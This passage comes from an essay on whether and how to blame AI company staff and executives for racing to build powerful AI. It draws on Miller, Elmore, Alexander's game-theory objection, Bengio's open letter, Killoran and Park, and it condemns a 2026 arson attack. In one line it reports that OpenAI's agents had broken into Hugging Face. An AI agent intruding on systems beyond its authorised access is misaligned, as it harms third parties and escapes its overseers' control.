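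Miller replied that he *wanted* to polarise people. He wrote that critics had spent a decade talking politely to AI developers, and well-meaning people had joined the companies to change them from within. Yet progress in making AI powerful was still outpacing progress in making it safe. He argued that once the critics had lost their influence, it would be too late to start shaming anyone.

The Anthropic employee who saw about a 25% chance that their own job was a horrible mistake thought "evil" was the wrong word for the staff. In the employee's view, they ranged from unremarkable people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled ones. The employee wrote that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it. Instead of calling people evil, the employee wanted critics to condemn particular acts, such as breaking a commitment or making a cowardly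 public statement to please somebody.

When a critic pointed out that ignorance doesn't always remove responsibility, the employee conceded that it was very reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance. The employee also thought that working to make AI more capable at any company except Anthropic was probably quite bad for the world. Miller called the employee's argument special pleading from an insider. But Miller and the employee both accept that many people in the industry are failing morally and that others should tell them so.

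The employee's approach has an advantage in changing behaviour. A company criticised for dropping its promise to pause can restore the promise, but one whose staff are called evil has no obvious way to satisfy its critics short of closing. Calling people evil also gives them a reason to avoid the evidence, because it is more comfortable to decide that the danger isn't real than to see themselves as evil.

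An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that Miller's approach would not work on people like them. The researcher said it put them off talking to people who held such views, and compared it to the tactics of the animal rights group PETA. The target of a campaign has an obvious interest in calling it useless. But this researcher was reading a forum full of critics and had ordered a book that argues against building superintelligence, so a milder critic might have persuaded them.

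Shame may have more effect on people who have not yet joined. If Amodei is right that companies take notice when they lose a few recruits, a stigma that drove away some of a company's best applicants could influence the company even if no current employee felt ashamed.

#### Naming names

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, condemns people by name. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview, she says she called Joe Carlsmith a sellout when he joined Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She thinks people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI may partly hope their company wins.

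Carlsmith had already admitted that his shares could bias him. Elmore's criticism didn't stop him from taking the job, but it did affect a writer who later interviewed her. The writer had thought Carlsmith deserved some understanding because he seemed so anguished about his decision, but Elmore's verdict made the writer wonder whether that was too forgiving. Public blame can change what other people are willing to accept, even when its target ignores it.

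### Whom the shame reaches

In *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander noticed how friendly people who worried about AI were with the people building it. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one happy "fossil fuel community", where everyone would go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

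AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises his reason not to end the friendship: criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would build advanced AI first. This could happen in the prisoner's dilemma between the imaginary companies Alder and Birch, where racing earned each company one extra point whatever the other did. Suppose public blame now takes 2 points from Alder if it races, but Birch doesn't care what people think.

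| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Alder now does better by pausing, whatever Birch does, but Birch still does better by racing. Blame has therefore stopped Alder, the company with a conscience, and given Birch the best result in the game. If Birch also lost 2 points from blame, both would pause.

But that doesn't make the blame a mistake. The world now has one racer instead of two, which would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% in the version of the game where two racers doubled the danger. Shaming Alder makes things worse only if Birch is much more dangerous without Alder in the race, perhaps because Alder had been setting an example or had discovered safety methods that Birch copied. Alexander's objection, like the lesser-evil argument, therefore needs evidence that the careful company reduces the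 danger from others by more than it adds.

Events since 2022 support part of his prediction. Anthropic was the company most likely to care what safety-minded people thought, and Benton and Coxon both left it within about two weeks of each other in 2026. But Anthropic stayed at the front of the race despite criticism, and in February 2026, with its critics watching, it dropped its promise to pause.

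The resignations also had effects outside Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) summarises Coxon as accusing AI firms in general of recklessly rushing to build models that improve themselves. Earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, but Nolan reported that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that public attention to AI risk had surged within days, and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it.

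Coxon's resignation was only one cause of those calls. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and people at several companies had already asked for help slowing down. Still, criticism from a former employee of one careful company helped bring scrutiny to the whole industry, a possibility Alexander's argument did not allow for. The episode also counts against Miller, because Coxon gave up valuable shares to accuse companies, and people took him seriously even though he called no one evil.

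### Bengio's appeal to safety staff

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter asking the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work to do the same. He did not mean "to pass judgement on those who choose to continue", and he granted that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. He asked his readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of something that might be pushing humanity towards the brink.

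Bengio was harder on the chief executives. He wrote that they face real constraints from shareholders, profit and the race they believe they are in, but that they have often spoken about the danger and done too little about it. He rejected both the argument that America must beat China and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally, because, he argued, no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, it matters much less who wins, and the lesser-evil argument loses most of its force.

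Bengio also wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. His account supports the worry about calling people evil, since the prospect of guilt kept him from looking at the evidence. It also suggests that the people who most need criticism may be the least able to hear it from an enemy, whereas Bengio wrote as somebody who had made the same mistake.

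One objection is that he asked the wrong people to leave. A company may slow down a little if it loses an engineer who makes models more powerful, but if a safety researcher resigns, it may go just as fast with less care. The companies would then have fewer people who worry about the danger, and might be less interested in hiring more of them.

Bengio answered part of this by arguing that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of getting the next model ready to sell. He added that people who leave can do something useful elsewhere, and gave the example of LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was therefore recruiting as well as advising, which is fair if he has a better use for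 their talents.

Whether a researcher should leave depends on how good the replacement would be and how much the researcher could achieve outside. Someone who can delay the release of an unsafe model has more reason to stay than someone whose managers ignore every report. A researcher who leaves may do more good by explaining why in public, as Benton did when he moved to METR to assess the companies from outside.

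### Blame as a way to find out what went wrong

Blame can also be useful for what it reveals. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) discuss what happens when people blame the AI itself. One of their examples is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families alleged that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care to elderly patients, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of them appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every decision.

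Killoran and Park agree that an algorithm can't be morally responsible, and that blaming it can shield the executives who chose to use it. But they think the complaints contain evidence. They sort them into three kinds:

- People who say they don't know how a system works point to a lack of transparency.
- People who say they could not overrule it point to an institution that gave the machine too much authority.
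- People who say that it crossed a moral line point to a failure in the standards for designing and using it.

An investigator can then ask which designers, managers or regulators were responsible for that part, much as investigators do in aviation and medicine. They cannot always trace every cause of an accident, but they can still find out who decided what.

Killoran and Park's point also applies to companies that blame one another, although the two were writing about something else. "The algorithm decided" and "competition forced us" both describe a decision as if nobody had made it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, particular people wrote the new policy, and Karnofsky has taken significant responsibility for it. We learn more by asking who decided, what they knew and what else they considered than by arguing about whether the race is to blame. The answers may even show that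 the pressure was as bad as the company claimed.

Blaming the wrong person leaves the cause of the mistake in place. If a hospital sacks a nurse for giving the wrong drug and never notices that the two bottles look identical, another nurse will make the same mistake. An AI company could dismiss a reckless manager after an accident and keep the release schedule that made the manager reckless. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and it doesn't show that institutions that use their approach to blame have fewer accidents.

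### Blaming players while changing the game

Critics can blame both the companies and the competition between them. A fine on racing would fall on Alder and Birch equally, which would fix the main weakness of shame. Shame can also help bring about the fine, because voters rarely get angry with a set of incentives, and most politicians have little reason to confront a powerful industry unless voters are angry with it.

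Rules can also make blame more accurate. Benton argues that there won't be enough political will to restrain the companies as long as the public can't see what the most advanced models are doing. He wants the companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessments. With that information, people could tell a careful company from a careless one and criticise each for what it had done.

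Bengio both appealed to individuals and called for regulation within a week. His letter to AI workers appeared on 8 October 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on 13 October that Bengio had joined a call for an international body to oversee AI. He said he appealed to individuals partly because he did not expect enough regulation to arrive in time.

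Some protesters have combined them in a single demand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march that gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Its organisers wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did. That is close to asking them to say "Stop all of us, including me," and a company that blames competition should find it easy to accept. But a demand with such a condition is hard to rally people around, and the march drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

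The two approaches compete for time and money. PauseAI US began with protests at the companies' offices, but Elmore told Shapira that it now focuses on connecting voters with their elected representatives, and she has moved from San Francisco to Washington. She said polls show that 60% to 80% of the public supports the group's proposals, depending on the question. A group whose proposals are that popular may gain more from persuading a hesitant senator than from shaming another engineer. Elmore still does both, and posting an insult on social media takes little time or money.

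Blaming the companies also makes it harder to regulate them when it drives away people whom the rule-makers need. Much of the public evidence about the companies comes from current and former employees, including Coxon, Benton and Hubinger. If staff expect abuse from critics, fewer of them will pass on what they know. Indiscriminate blame may drive away companies too. If campaigners are as harsh with a company that supports a binding law as with one that lobbies against it, they give neither a reason to support the law.

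Criticism is more useful when it leaves people room to improve and falls most heavily on those with the most influence. A founder who lobbied against regulation should face more criticism than a junior engineer who signed a petition supporting it. The public may also get less than it needs if it treats a chief executive's resignation as a victory, because a successor who faces the same investors and rivals may change very little.

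### Criticism, harassment and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he was reportedly carrying a manifesto that listed other AI executives' names and home addresses, and he had posted 34 messages in an online chat run by PauseAI. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment."

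Moral criticism gives reasons for objecting to what somebody has done, and the person can answer it, whereas harassment tries to frighten people whatever they might say in reply. Calling Carlsmith a sellout is harsh, but he had explained his decision publicly and could defend it. Publishing his address or following his family would be harassment even if everything Elmore said about him were true. The ostracism Miller wants is usually lawful, since people can choose their friends. But he also says AI workers should be punished, and that is a matter for courts, which can punish people only for breaking the law.

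Someone who believes that a chief executive may kill everyone might see violence as the lesser evil. That reasoning has the same weakness as a company's lesser-evil argument, because it relies on one person's confident guess about what will happen next. The replacement problem is even worse for the attacker. A company whose chief executive is in hospital still has its chips, staff and investors, and can appoint somebody else within a day.

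Careless language from campaigners can make violence more likely. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

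Transformer doubts that warning the public about extinction leads to violence by itself. Climate activists have warned of an existential threat for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only suggestive, since most climate activists expect a gradual disaster, while some people who fear AI think they have a few years left. Transformer also suggests that political organising may give angry people an alternative to violence.
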